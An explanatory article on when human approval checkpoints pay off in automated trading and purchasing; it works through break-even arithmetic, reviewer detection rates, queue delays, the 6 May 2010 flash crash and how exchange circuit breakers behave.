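# Human approval as a circuit breaker in automated trading and purchasing

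## What a human checkpoint does, and a test for when it pays

In automated trading, computer programs choose and send orders in financial markets. In automated purchasing, a company's software forecasts demand, compares the forecast with the stock at hand and sends orders to suppliers. Many firms let routine orders go straight through but hold the largest or most unusual ones until an employee approves, changes or rejects them. A human checkpoint is a point where an automated action waits for a person's decision in this way.

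A human checkpoint resembles a stock exchange's circuit breaker, a rule that automatically halts or limits trading when prices move by a set amount. Both interrupt a process that might otherwise run too far. But a checkpoint relies on a person's judgement, which takes time, costs money and is sometimes wrong. Firms now face the same choice between automatic rules and human judgement when they use AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that plan and take actions, such as placing orders, by themselves.

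### How large orders arise, and how they go wrong

Automated trading in securities markets usually involves two kinds of program. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which lists the controls that investment firms need for algorithmic trading, separates investment decision algorithms, which determine what to buy or sell, from order execution algorithms, which generate the orders and send them to trading venues. A fund's decision program may call for a million shares, which an execution program then buys through thousands of orders of a few hundred shares each. Nobody can approve that many orders individually, and each one looks harmless. A person can usefully judge only the decision to buy a million shares, or the behaviour of the execution program as a whole.

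Mistakes in automated trading also affect people outside the firm that makes them. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a British financial regulator's study of firms that trade with their own money, describes algorithmic traders as a major source of liquidity (how much people can buy or sell at once without moving the price much) and a significant influence on how prices form.

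Supply-chain software often orders enough to keep a target amount in stock or on order, such as six weeks of expected demand. Suppose a product normally sells 1,000 units a week, and the software orders 1,000 units a week to replace them. If sales jump to 1,200 and the software raises its forecast to match, the target rises from 6,000 to 7,200 units. The software then orders 2,400 units, 1,200 to replace what customers bought and 1,200 to reach the new target. Sales have risen by 20%, but the order has risen by 140%. The larger order is right if the extra demand lasts, but if it came from one customer's one-off purchase, the firm has more than a week of stock it didn't need.

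That second case is an automated overreaction, in which software responds more strongly than the news or change in demand warrants, often because it is reacting to the effects of its own earlier actions. The simplest cause is an error, such as a person typing an extra zero or faulty code sending the same order repeatedly. The program may also work correctly but receive false inputs, such as prices from a feed that stopped updating a minute ago. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), a guide from the futures industry's trade association, recommends that trading systems check incoming data for such faults, for instance by measuring the time since the last update or the distance from an average price, and block orders while staff investigate.

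Feedback is harder to catch. A program sells because the price has fallen, its sales push the price lower, and the lower price triggers more selling by the same program and others. Each order may be a sensible response to the latest price, and the excess appears only in the total, so a reviewer who looks at orders one at a time could reasonably approve every one.

### Four controls

Firms have four different devices for interrupting software. People tend to call all of them "human oversight", although one involves no human.

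When approval comes before the action, an order stays inside the firm until someone releases it. The European Commission requires a form of this when a firm still wants to submit an order that its own limits have blocked. The release must be temporary, apply to a specific trade and be used only in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify it, and a designated individual must authorise it. Such a limit is a hard block for the trader, who cannot override it. A soft block is a warning that the trader can dismiss. It gives the trader a second look at the order but does not involve anyone else.

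With a pause that a person must lift, the software stops by itself and someone decides whether it may start again. Under the same regulation, a trading system must switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated staff member re-enables it. FIA recommends the same limit but would let the trading firm choose the number, since the right figure depends on the strategy.

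A kill switch cancels a system's open orders and stops it from sending new ones, but it cannot reverse completed trades. FIA treats it as a last resort, to be used after a qualitative decision when other actions have failed or are not feasible, and adds that good limits at the trader, the broker and the exchange may make it redundant. The important difference from the pause is that a system with a kill switch keeps trading if nobody acts, while a system that has paused itself stays stopped.

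The last device is an automatic limit that involves no person. The regulation requires price collars, which block orders outside set price parameters, along with maximum order values, maximum order volumes and limits on the number of messages. Exchange circuit breakers are also automatic limits. Such limits act at the speed of the software and aren't subject to fatigue, but a size limit blocks any order above it, whether or not the order is a mistake. FIA also warns that price bands may become too narrow in stressed markets, in which case they block orders at prices that have become reasonable.

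*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a similar, common classification that places the human in the loop (approving each decision), on the loop (monitoring and stepping in on exceptions) or over the loop (setting objectives and reviewing aggregate performance). Someone who approves orders is in the loop, someone who operates a kill switch is on the loop, and someone who sets the automatic limits is over the loop. It also notes that on-the-loop monitoring needs a signal that separates bad actions from unusual ones. Finding that signal is most of the difficulty in trading and purchasing, where the largest order of the year is unusual even if it is legitimate.

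### Why put a person there at all

The obvious reason to have a person approve orders is to catch errors. An automatic limit is better for gross errors, since it can reject an order for ten times the company's annual needs instantly and for free. A reviewer is useful for less extreme orders that are strange enough to question but not to reject outright by rule.

A second reason is that people sometimes have information the software lacks. A buyer may know that last week's surge came from a single customer, or that a supplier is about to close for repairs. The reviewer can then override the software by changing or rejecting its proposal. But a reviewer who works from the same numbers as the software, with less time to process them, has little to add.

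The third reason for a human checkpoint is to slow a feedback loop. FIA describes how an exchange can slow trading by switching from continuous trading to an auction, in which orders collect for a while without matching. This gives participants time to react to new information and lets the market attract more liquidity. The benefit comes from the delay, which a timer can provide more cheaply than a person can. A delay can also make the swings larger if the loop keeps responding to old information. And a checkpoint at one firm slows only that firm's share of the loop.

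Regulators sometimes give credit just for having a person involved. European rules exempt decision algorithms from their testing requirements if the orders go to market only by non-automated means and with human intervention. That is reasonable if the person would notice a bad order, but less so otherwise. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, argues that a checkpoint's existence is not enough evidence of safety. The paper proposes that firms count the errors reviewers correct, the errors they accept, the correct outputs they needlessly change, and the ambiguous cases they pass upward. By attaching prices to those counts, a firm can work out whether the checkpoint saves more than it costs.

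### The break-even test

Suppose that a firm's software flags an order, perhaps because of its size, and the firm must either let it go or send it to a reviewer. With probability p the order is wrong. The reviewer stops a share h of wrong orders and each stop avoids a loss L, so the expected gain is p·h·L. With probability 1 − p the order is sound, and review can then only do harm. It delays the order by T hours at a cost of c per hour, and in a share f of cases the reviewer wrongly rejects it, at a cost of B in lost profit. The reviewer's time costs w either way. Review pays when

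p·h·L > (1 − p)(c·T + f·B) + w

The figures below describe an invented purchase order.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | chance that a flagged order is wrong | 1% |
| L | loss avoided by stopping a wrong order | $500,000 |
| c·T | cost of delaying a sound order | $1,000 |
| f | share of sound orders wrongly rejected | 5% |
| B | profit lost on each of those | $20,000 |
| w | cost of the reviewer's time | $50 |
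| h | share of wrong orders the reviewer stops | varies |

The right-hand side is 0.99 × ($1,000 + $1,000) + $50 = $2,030. If the reviewer stops 60% of wrong orders, the left-hand side is $3,000 and review gains $970 per flagged order. At 30%, it is $1,500 and review loses $530. Review breaks even when h, the share of wrong orders the reviewer stops, is $2,030 / $5,000, or about 0.41.

The reviewer's pay is the only cost certain to appear in a budget, but it is only about 2.5% of the total here. Delay and wrong rejections make up the rest in equal parts, so a firm that counts only salaries will greatly underestimate what its checkpoint costs.

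Review also makes the firm's decisions less accurate in this example, even when it saves money. Without a reviewer, all flagged orders go out, and 99% of them are sound. With a reviewer who stops 60% of wrong orders and rejects 5% of sound ones, the firm handles only about 94.7% correctly. The checkpoint still saves money because a wrong order costs 25 times as much as a wrong rejection. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a study of when an AI classifier should hand cases to a person, gives separate rules for accuracy and cost. Review improves accuracy if the reviewer is right more often than the model on the cases the reviewer receives. It lowers cost if the expected loss from the automatic decision is greater than the price of review plus the expected loss from the reviewer's mistakes. The cost rule is the one to use for rare and expensive errors.

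The choice of which orders to flag matters as much as the reviewer. At h = 0.6, review breaks even when p, the share of flagged orders that are wrong, is about 0.7%; at h = 0.3, p must be about 1.35%. A firm that broadens its trigger as a precaution flags more sound orders, which lowers p and may make a profitable checkpoint lose money even with the same reviewer.

There is also the rival option of letting the software reject every flagged order outright. In the terms of the test, this stops all the wrong orders and all the sound ones, with no delay and no reviewer. At p = 1% it would avoid $5,000 and forfeit $19,800 per flagged order, a terrible bargain. As p rises the picture changes, and above roughly 8% the automatic rejection beats a reviewer with an h of 0.6. So review has a middle range, in this example from about 0.7% to 8%. Below it the firm should let the orders go, and above it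 the firm should block them. (The upper figure assumes that a blocked sound order costs its full $20,000. If staff can resubmit it in a smaller size, automatic blocking looks better still.)

Work on other kinds of review makes much the same comparison. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) compares the review costs that automation saves with the fraud that a reviewer would have caught, and solves for the review cost at which the two are equal. It includes separate terms for the reviewer's sensitivity and for legitimate payments that the system blocks. Its parameters are settings for a sensitivity analysis, not market prices. The values in the purchase order example above are also illustrative, especially h.

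### How many wrong orders does a reviewer stop?

No general figure for h exists. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the research on human oversight of automated systems as mixed, with over-reliance on the system's output among the known failings. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates monitoring, which means detecting signs of a problem, from intervention, which requires the opportunity and resources to act on it. In the test, h is therefore the share of wrong orders the reviewer notices multiplied by the share of those the reviewer stops. A reviewer who notices 80% of wrong orders but can stop only half of those, because the trading desk outranks the reviewer, has an h of 0.4, which is just below break-even in the example. A reviewer who clicks "approve" without reading has an h of zero, and the checkpoint then costs $1,040 per order in delay and wages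 without stopping any wrong orders.

The best evidence on how well people find rare faults comes from visual search tasks, such as baggage screening and radiology. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that when Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%. The invented purchase order also has a p of 1%, and a 30% miss rate would mean an h of 0.7, well above break-even. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates in real settings as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. A 95% miss rate would mean an h of 0.05, at which the example loses $1,780 per order.

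It is uncertain how far this applies to order review. An extra zero on a purchase order may be much easier to see than a knife in a suitcase, while an order based on a bad forecast may have nothing visibly wrong with it. But the mechanism seems likely to be general. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that earlier research consistently found that people demand more evidence before answering "yes" when targets are rare, so misses rise and false alarms usually fall. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets does not get worse. At the checkpoint, a low p would therefore tend to lower both h and f. Earlier work also found similar patterns in professionals and novices, so hiring experienced reviewers may not solve the problem.

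*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Only one improved detection. It gave people short bursts in which targets were common and told them whether they had answered correctly, but it also raised false alarms. Having two people search together did not help, which is a reason for caution at firms that rely on a second signature. Forcing people to answer more slowly did not help either, although Caruso and colleagues cite another experiment in which an enforced delay did reduce the bias. The purchasing equivalent of the successful remedy would be to slip test orders with known faults into the queue. That might keep reviewers alert, though they might also wrongly reject more orders. It would also give the firm a measured value of h, which most firms probably lack.

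### The time condition

The test treats L as fixed, but the loss a reviewer can still avoid may shrink while the reviewer thinks, so review must finish before most of the damage is done. This condition mainly concerns software that is already acting, because an order waiting for approval does no damage. Suppose a faulty program will lose $500,000 at an even rate over ten minutes. Stopping it after one minute saves $450,000, while stopping it after eight minutes saves $100,000. With p at 1% and h at 0.6, the expected gain from review falls from $2,700 to $600.

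The European Commission requires real-time alerts within five seconds of the event, but it requires the people who receive them only to respond "in a timely manner". The five-second limit therefore covers only the machine's part of the delay, which is probably the shorter part. If a program can do most of its harm before someone can read an alert, find the cause and reach a colleague with the authority to act, a kill switch comes too late, which leaves a choice between an automatic limit and a pause that starts by itself.

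The market may move while an order waits for approval. A stock with an annual volatility of 20% (the standard deviation of its return over a year) has a standard deviation of about 0.2% over ten minutes of trading, because volatility grows with the square root of time and a trading year contains nearly 10,000 ten-minute intervals. On a $50 million order, that is roughly $100,000. The price is about as likely to move in the firm's favour as against it, so this amount is a risk rather than an expected cost and does not belong in c·T. That term should include the average loss from delay, such as when a trading signal fades while the order waits or a shelf stands empty because the purchase went out a day late. A firm that enters the whole $100,000 as a cost will overstate the cost of review and may skip reviews that are worth doing.

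### The queue condition

So far T has been the delay for a single order. Reviewers usually face several, and the delay then depends mostly on how busy they are. In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random at an average rate of λ per hour, and one reviewer handles them in order of arrival at an average rate of μ per hour, with random review times. The average time from arrival to decision, waiting included, is

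1/(μ − λ)

A reviewer who can handle 12 cases an hour averages five minutes on each. When 6 cases arrive per hour, the average case takes 10 minutes, including the wait. When 11 arrive, it takes an hour, six times as long, though the workload has not quite doubled. At 12 or more, the queue and the average delay keep growing for as long as the rush lasts.

Longer waits raise the right-hand side of the break-even test. Suppose the $1,000 delay cost in the purchasing example came from a ten-minute wait, so that c is $6,000 an hour. At 11 flags an hour, the delay costs $6,000 per sound order, and the right-hand side rises from $2,030 to $6,980. The left-hand side is only $5,000 even for a perfect reviewer, with an h of 1. With an h of 0.6, the reviewer stops paying for itself at about 9 flags an hour, when the average case takes 20 minutes, even though the reviewer still has a quarter of the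 day free.

Delays grow when review times vary more, because a few hard cases, such as those that need phone calls, hold up all the easy ones behind them. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula that accounts for this variability. If the average review still takes five minutes but the variance of review times is three times as large as in the simple model, the waiting part of the delay doubles. At 11 flags an hour, the average case then takes 115 minutes instead of 60.

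Market stress or a sudden shortage is likely to cause both problems at once. Prices and quantities leave their usual ranges, so more orders trip the limits just when speed matters. Many of the additional flags may fall on sound orders, because the limits reflect calmer conditions, and p then falls while T rises. But p could rise instead if stress produces more orders that are wrong. A firm would have to check its own past flags to find out.

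In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, reviewers adapt to pressure by raising the level of risk at which they check a case. Time spent on one case delays all the others, so even a reviewer who correctly weighs delay against error will do this. In one of their calculations, the threshold rises from an error risk of about 11% to about 33% when risky cases become more common, so a case with a 20% chance of being wrong is no longer checked. This result comes from a model without field data, and the claim that busy periods are often also risky rests on examples such as end-of-quarter reporting, not on measurement. That overlap is plausible for trading, and it means that h could drop at the same time as T climbs.

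European firms must stress-test their trading systems and controls once a year, using twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. The tests the regulation spells out put a load on computers. If the flags doubled too, the reviewer who normally gets 6 an hour would get 12, the point at which the queue has no stable length.

When there are more flags than reviewers can handle, taking them in order of arrival wastes the reviewers' time. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* proves that, with room for only k reviews, costs are lowest if the reviewer gets the k cases with the largest expected saving, and that cases with no expected saving should not be sent even if a reviewer is free. The firm still has to decide beforehand what happens to orders nobody reviews. If they go out unexamined, h is zero for those orders. If they lapse, every sound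 order among them costs the full B, and if they wait, the delay keeps adding to c·T.

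## The flash crash of 6 May 2010: two kinds of pause in one afternoon

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 was a steep fall and recovery in US share prices that took about half an hour. During the crash, a futures exchange halted its busiest stock-index contract for five seconds under an automatic rule. Separately, many trading firms' own systems switched themselves off at the same time and stayed off until staff decided whether to resume trading.

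The standard account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the US agencies that regulate futures and securities. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017), a study of the futures market that day, quotes the agencies' timeline at length.

### A sale tied to volume

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, when prices were already volatile and liquidity was thinning, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The E-mini is a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 index. The company used an execution algorithm that was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale finished.

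CFTC and SEC staff noted that the same company had spread an earlier sale of similar size over several hours, using both orders entered by hand and algorithms that took account of price and time. So a reviewer could have been right to approve the sale of 6 May as a sensible hedge and still have missed the problem with how the algorithm would carry it out.

Traders often tie sales to volume because heavy trading usually means that many people are willing to buy. It can also mean that the same contracts are changing hands repeatedly, and staff found that high-frequency traders (firms that trade very often and hold positions briefly) were passing contracts among themselves. Suppose each contract the algorithm sells creates k contracts of volume within the minute. The next minute's sales are then 9% of the other volume plus 0.09k times the last minute's sales. This eventually raises the selling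 rate by about 10% at k = 1 and about 82% at k = 5. Above about k = 11, sales keep growing for as long as the traders keep passing contracts on. These values of k are invented, but they show how a rule meant to keep selling gentle can speed it up by responding to volume that its own sales created.

High-frequency traders, other intermediaries and longer-term buyers bought first. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares or index funds, which spread the selling to the stock market. The intermediaries could not hold much of what they bought. Kirilenko and colleagues found that their combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts on any of the four days studied, whereas the algorithm had sold about 35,000 by 2:45. By then, buy orders had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, which was under 1% of the amount at the start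 of the day and equal to about 24 seconds of selling at the algorithm's average pace.

### Five seconds in Chicago

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) automatically paused trading in the E-mini. Many traders leave stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level. In a thin market, one stop order can push the price down far enough to trigger the next, and so on. The CME's system pauses trading if such a chain would move the price beyond a set range, which for the E-mini was 6 index points, or roughly half a percent at the time.

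During the pause traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades took place. An auction then set a single reopening price, and normal trading resumed at 2:45:33. Prices steadied and soon began to rise. By 3:08 the E-mini was close to its level before the drop.

No person decided to stop the market or restart it, and the five-second pause was hardly long enough for anyone to form a view. If the pause helped, it probably did so by letting buy orders collect before the next trade. It did not stop the original seller, whose algorithm sold its remaining 40,000 or so contracts while prices were recovering, so the market could evidently absorb the sale once buyers were there.

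It is less certain that the pause brought traders back. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined the order book at millisecond precision and found another possible cause. From about the time the crash began, reports of trades in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, reached the market later and later. When the delay hit 90 seconds, shortly after the CME's pause, the late reports began to carry a label marking them as delayed, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may therefore have returned because they could again tell old prices from new ones. Aldrich and colleagues call the finding preliminary and allow that the pause may have been necessary for the recovery without being sufficient. With only one crash and two possible causes so close together, the order of events cannot show whether the pause brought traders back.

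### The pauses inside trading firms

In the stock market, many firms' systems stopped trading when prices moved past thresholds that the firms themselves had set. The purpose, as CFTC and SEC staff describe it, was to let traders and risk managers assess the situation before trading resumed. Those people had a lot to check:

- whether the prices were real or came from faulty data
- what the moves had done to the firm's risk limits and its profit or loss for the day
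- whether exchanges would later cancel some of the trades
- whether the firm's systems could handle the volume

Some also feared that a catastrophe had happened somewhere and that they had not heard about it yet.

These worries were reasonable. If Aldrich and colleagues are right about the late trade reports, some of the data were misleading. Firms also risked losing money if trades were cancelled. Suppose a firm buys 1,000 shares at $10 in a stock that traded at $40 minutes before, then sells them at $30, for an apparent profit of $20,000. If the exchange later cancels the purchase because the price was absurd but lets the sale stand, the firm has sold 1,000 shares it doesn't own. Buying them back at $40 costs it $10,000 more than it received. Exchanges decided which trades to cancel only after the market had closed, so nobody could know during the crash which prices were safe to trade at.

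Some market makers, the firms that continually offer both to buy and to sell, responded by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices. Others offered smaller quantities, and a significant number withdrew altogether. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but volume had surged so much that they could keep up with only a few of their usual securities.

Each stock has its own buy and sell orders, so a withdrawal of traders that would be tolerable across the index could leave a single stock with almost no buyers. Exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of securities but trade like a single share, had a further weakness because market makers value them from the prices of their holdings, and those prices were now in doubt. Sell orders kept arriving, many of them small investors' stop orders. Where no serious bids remained, these orders were executed against stub quotes,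 which are bids at prices such as one cent that market makers keep only to satisfy a duty to quote.

Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level, and the exchanges cancelled those trades. Accenture reached its low more than three minutes after the E-mini resumed trading. The five-second pause may have helped the futures, but it did not quickly bring buyers back to individual stocks.

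### Why each firm was right to pause

The break-even test shows how strong the case for pausing can look from inside a firm. A hypothetical market maker that normally earns $50,000 a day would lose about $1,300 in profit during a ten-minute pause. Suppose there is a 5% chance that something is badly wrong, trading through it would lose $1 million, and a check would catch 60% of such cases. The expected gain from checking is then $30,000, so the pause would be worthwhile even if it cost the firm ten times as much in lost profit.

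That calculation ignores the effect on everyone else in the market. Suppose twenty firms of equal size are bidding for a stock, and a sell order moves the price in inverse proportion to the total quantity they bid for. The same order moves the price about 5% further if one firm leaves, and ten times as far if eighteen leave. Each departure does more damage as fewer firms remain, but a firm's own calculation is the same whether it leaves first or last.

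One firm's pause can also trigger another's. If one system pauses after a 3% fall and another after 4%, the first firm's withdrawal makes it more likely that the next sell order will trigger the second pause. The pauses then form a feedback loop of the kind they were meant to interrupt, even if each system works as designed and every human reviewer makes a sensible decision.

The CME's pause stopped everyone, so sellers could not trade against an empty market while buyers were thinking. A private pause removes one firm's bids but leaves everyone else's sell orders active. That is a strong reason to put the pause at the exchange. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a trade-press report, describes an advisory committee's proposal to do so for most stocks through limit up-limit down, the rule that keeps a stock's price within a moving band.

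### Rival accounts of the crash

The argument about private pauses depends on the claim that withdrawal did real damage, and other researchers emphasise other factors. Kirilenko and colleagues had a record of E-mini trades from 3 to 6 May that identified the account on each side. They classified accounts as intermediaries by their behaviour on the first three days and kept that classification for the day of the crash, even if the accounts then behaved differently. They then compared each group's holdings with prices, second by second.

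High-frequency traders tended to buy during seconds when the price was rising and sell during seconds when it was falling, and this pattern did not change during the crash. Slower intermediaries, classified in the study as Market Makers, normally did the reverse, but their pattern changed during the crash. This counts against the popular story that the fastest traders suddenly changed their behaviour when prices fell. They seem to have done little to dampen price moves on ordinary days either.

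The study provides much less evidence about the private pauses in single stocks, because it covers one futures contract and uses data on completed trades, which don't show withdrawn bids. It also isn't independent support for the official account of the futures market, because CFTC and SEC staff based that account partly on an early version of the same research.

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash*, point to a breakdown in arbitrage between markets. Normally, if a large sale makes the E-mini cheap, arbitrageurs buy it and sell SPY, so the seller indirectly reaches buyers in both markets. When arbitrageurs stop, the seller has only the buyers in the E-mini market, and the same order moves the price much further. A summary in the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge reports that prices had stopped matching across trading venues just before the crash, and that the stocks where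 this happened first were the first to fall.

This account fits the argument about withdrawal quite well, though it changes the timing. An arbitrageur needs to trade in two places at once, so doubt about either price is enough to keep it out. But if arbitrage failed before the steep fall, some withdrawal was a cause of the crash as well as a response to it. Menkveld and Yueshen describe their evidence as suggestive, and we can't tell from a price gap whether arbitrageurs had paused to check their data, reached their risk limits or been too slow. According to Aldrich and colleagues, Menkveld and Yueshen also found large arbitrage opportunities before and after the CME's pause, so the five-second pause evidently did not reconnect the markets straight away.

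US authorities later alleged that a London trader, Navinder Sarao, had also contributed to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel in order to mislead others about supply or demand. Aldrich and colleagues found a build-up of sell orders consistent with this, but the orders were far from the current price, where such imbalances had little or no relationship to later price moves. They think it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, and conclude that the large sale and the unsettled market are enough to explain it, though they cannot rule out that algorithms reacted to his orders.

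### What nobody can rerun

None of this work can show what would have happened if the firms had kept trading. Aldrich and colleagues point out that researchers cannot recreate the day because they have neither the specifications of the algorithms that were running nor the strategies of the people trading by hand.

The recovery in prices within minutes is weak evidence that the firms should have stayed in the market. The exchanges cancelled the most profitable trades made near the bottom, and prices recovered partly because the same firms came back, perhaps because they were satisfied with the results of their checks. If nobody had paused, the crash might have been shallower, but a firm might also have traded on bad data until it ran out of money, and a worse crash might have followed.

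The evidence on why firms paused comes from what they told the regulators afterwards, and firms have a strong incentive to describe leaving the market as careful risk management. Their explanations are plausible, but they don't show which withdrawals a person chose and which happened because the software stopped and nobody got round to restarting it. This matters for judging human checkpoints because a quicker review would have helped where the software was waiting to be restarted, but might have made no difference where a person had decided to withdraw.

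I think the case that private pauses worsened the crash in single stocks is still fairly strong. The official account, the timing of the one-cent trades and the way order books work all support it. How much of the damage the pauses caused is unknown.

### Price moves faster than a person can react

The flash crash lasted long enough for staff to look at a screen, but Johnson and co-authors studied much faster events in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013). Its preprint, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), describes a search through US stock prices from 2006 to 2011, recorded to the millisecond, for large moves that lasted less than 1.5 seconds. The search found 18,520, which is about 12 per trading day across the market even if spread over six full years.

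The researchers argue that people and machines both trade during longer price moves, but that only machines can respond to crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or upward spikes shorter than about 950. No human approval step can work at that speed, and a five-second pause would begin after most of the move had finished, so the only remaining safeguard is limits set in advance.

The count of ultrafast price moves is easier to accept than the explanation that feedback between algorithms caused them. A price record shows how fast a move was, but not who traded or why. A single large order, possibly sent by a person, can run through a thin set of bids within milliseconds without any such feedback. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, compared these moves in US stocks over different years and found that liquidity plays a dominant role. That makes the single-order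 explanation more credible, although algorithms may themselves cause liquidity to disappear.

The measured speed of an event can also depend on whether a researcher uses the time of the trade or the time of the report. *To slow, or not to slow?* (2017) plots half a second of trading in the energy company Suncor on an otherwise typical day. Trades made at different moments on different exchanges reached the market-wide feed together, in batches.

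It is unclear how common these events are now. Henrichs and colleagues found similar patterns in different years, which suggests that the events were not confined to the period around the 2008 financial crisis. But similar patterns do not imply a similar frequency, and the average of 12 a day predates changes to the market's rules and much of its technology.

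## Exchange circuit breakers: what a forced pause does to prices

US regulators responded to the flash crash by lowering the thresholds of the market-wide circuit breaker and adding automatic pauses for single stocks. The evidence that such rules work is mixed, although firms that call their human checkpoint a circuit breaker assume they do. Pauses can bring buyers back, but traders who expect one may sell sooner.

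### How the US rules work

The market-wide rule goes back to 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6%. The Brady Report, from a presidential inquiry, argued that planned halts would be better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". US exchanges adopted their first halts in 1988. *Critical Market Crashes* points out that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers in 1987 and still suffered some of the largest losses, so the case for halts rested more on reasoning than on experience.

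The exchanges have since changed the thresholds several times. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by the exchanges and their industry regulator with advisers from large trading firms, describes the version in force since 2012:

1. Each morning, the system that distributes US share prices calculates levels 7%, 13% and 20% below the previous day's close of the S&P 500 index.
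2. From 9:30 a.m. it compares the index with those levels every second.
3. If the index falls 7%, all trading in stocks and stock options stops for 15 minutes. Each stock then reopens through an auction.
4. A fall of 13% stops trading for another 15 minutes. The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards.
5. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

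Limit up-limit down covers single stocks by setting a price band around each stock's average price over the previous five minutes. *Fragmentation and inefficiencies in US equity markets* (2019) gives band widths of 5%, 10% and 20%. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes. With an average price of $40 and a 5% band, nobody can trade below $38 or above $42, which rules out trades like the one-cent trades in Accenture during the flash crash. But the band moves with the average, so it only stops fast moves. A stock that loses 1% every minute is never more than about 2.5% below its five-minute average, so it could lose 45% in an hour without a pause.

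### Buyers who return and sellers who rush

The economists Greenwald and Stein made a well-known case for halts in 1991. *How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) summarises their argument that a halt gives up immediate trading in exchange for better information about what other traders want to do. A buyer may hesitate to bid during a steep fall because nobody knows how much more there is to sell. A halt lets that buyer learn the state of the market and come back.

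Subrahmanyam argued in 1994 that a circuit breaker can make a price fall worse. Traders who fear being unable to sell during a halt may rush to sell before it, which pushes the price towards the threshold that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Suppose an index closed yesterday at 100 and now stands at 94. A 7% fall, to 93, would halt trading. Five funds must each raise $10 million within ten minutes. A fund that sells everything at once pushes the price down and loses $30,000. A fund that spreads its sales over the ten minutes loses only $10,000, but a halt would make it miss the deadline and pay a penalty. Spreading the sales saves $20,000 but risks the penalty, so a fund facing a $200,000 penalty is better off selling at once if the chance of a halt is above 10%.

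Suppose also that the funds put that chance at 12%, and that each hurried sale lowers the index by 0.2 points and raises the apparent chance of a halt by 6 percentage points.

| Fund | Penalty | Hurries if the chance exceeds | Chance when it decides | Index after its sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $200,000 | 10% | 12% | 93.8 |
| B | $125,000 | 16% | 18% | 93.6 |
| C | $100,000 | 20% | 24% | 93.4 |
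| D | $80,000 | 25% | 30% | 93.2 |
| E | $62,500 | 32% | 36% | 93.0 |

The fifth sale triggers the halt. Without the rule, no fund would have had a reason to hurry, and buyers would have had ten minutes to absorb the same $50 million. Funds that foresaw each other's sales would start even earlier. But if fund C's penalty were only $50,000, it would wait, and so would D and E, leaving the index at 93.6. A real magnet effect could therefore appear on some days and not others.

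*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a whole market in which investors know the rule and take it into account. As the market nears the threshold, trading activity jumps and volatility rises drastically, which makes a halt more likely (the "magnet effect"). In a 2017 draft of the paper, a circuit breaker also tends to lower the share price. Investors' welfare can rise or fall, depending on how much of the trading shares risk and how much is irrational speculation, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023). The design of the trigger may matter too. In the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, the magnet effect is weaker when a halt responds to volatility instead of a price level.

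The benefit of a halt also depends on why prices fell. Hautsch and Horvath describe Harris's argument that halts help when uninformed trading has moved the price, but are a hindrance when informed traders are moving it. They also cite Bhattacharya and Spiegel's study of New York Stock Exchange halts from 1974 to 1988, which found that prices kept moving in the same direction after halts that followed news, but reversed after halts that followed an imbalance of orders. A pause gives prices a chance to recover from an overreaction, but if the news really is bad, it mostly postpones the lower price.

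Simulations that seem to favour halts often assume the easier case, in which an error starts the fall. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulates a market where erroneous orders push prices down and other traders sell to limit their losses. Circuit breakers and price limits both curb the fall, about equally well when their settings are the same. The paper warns that real prices often fall for reasons other than errors, and that a halt tied to an index can cause a sharper fall as traders hurry to sell.

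### Thresholds two points apart

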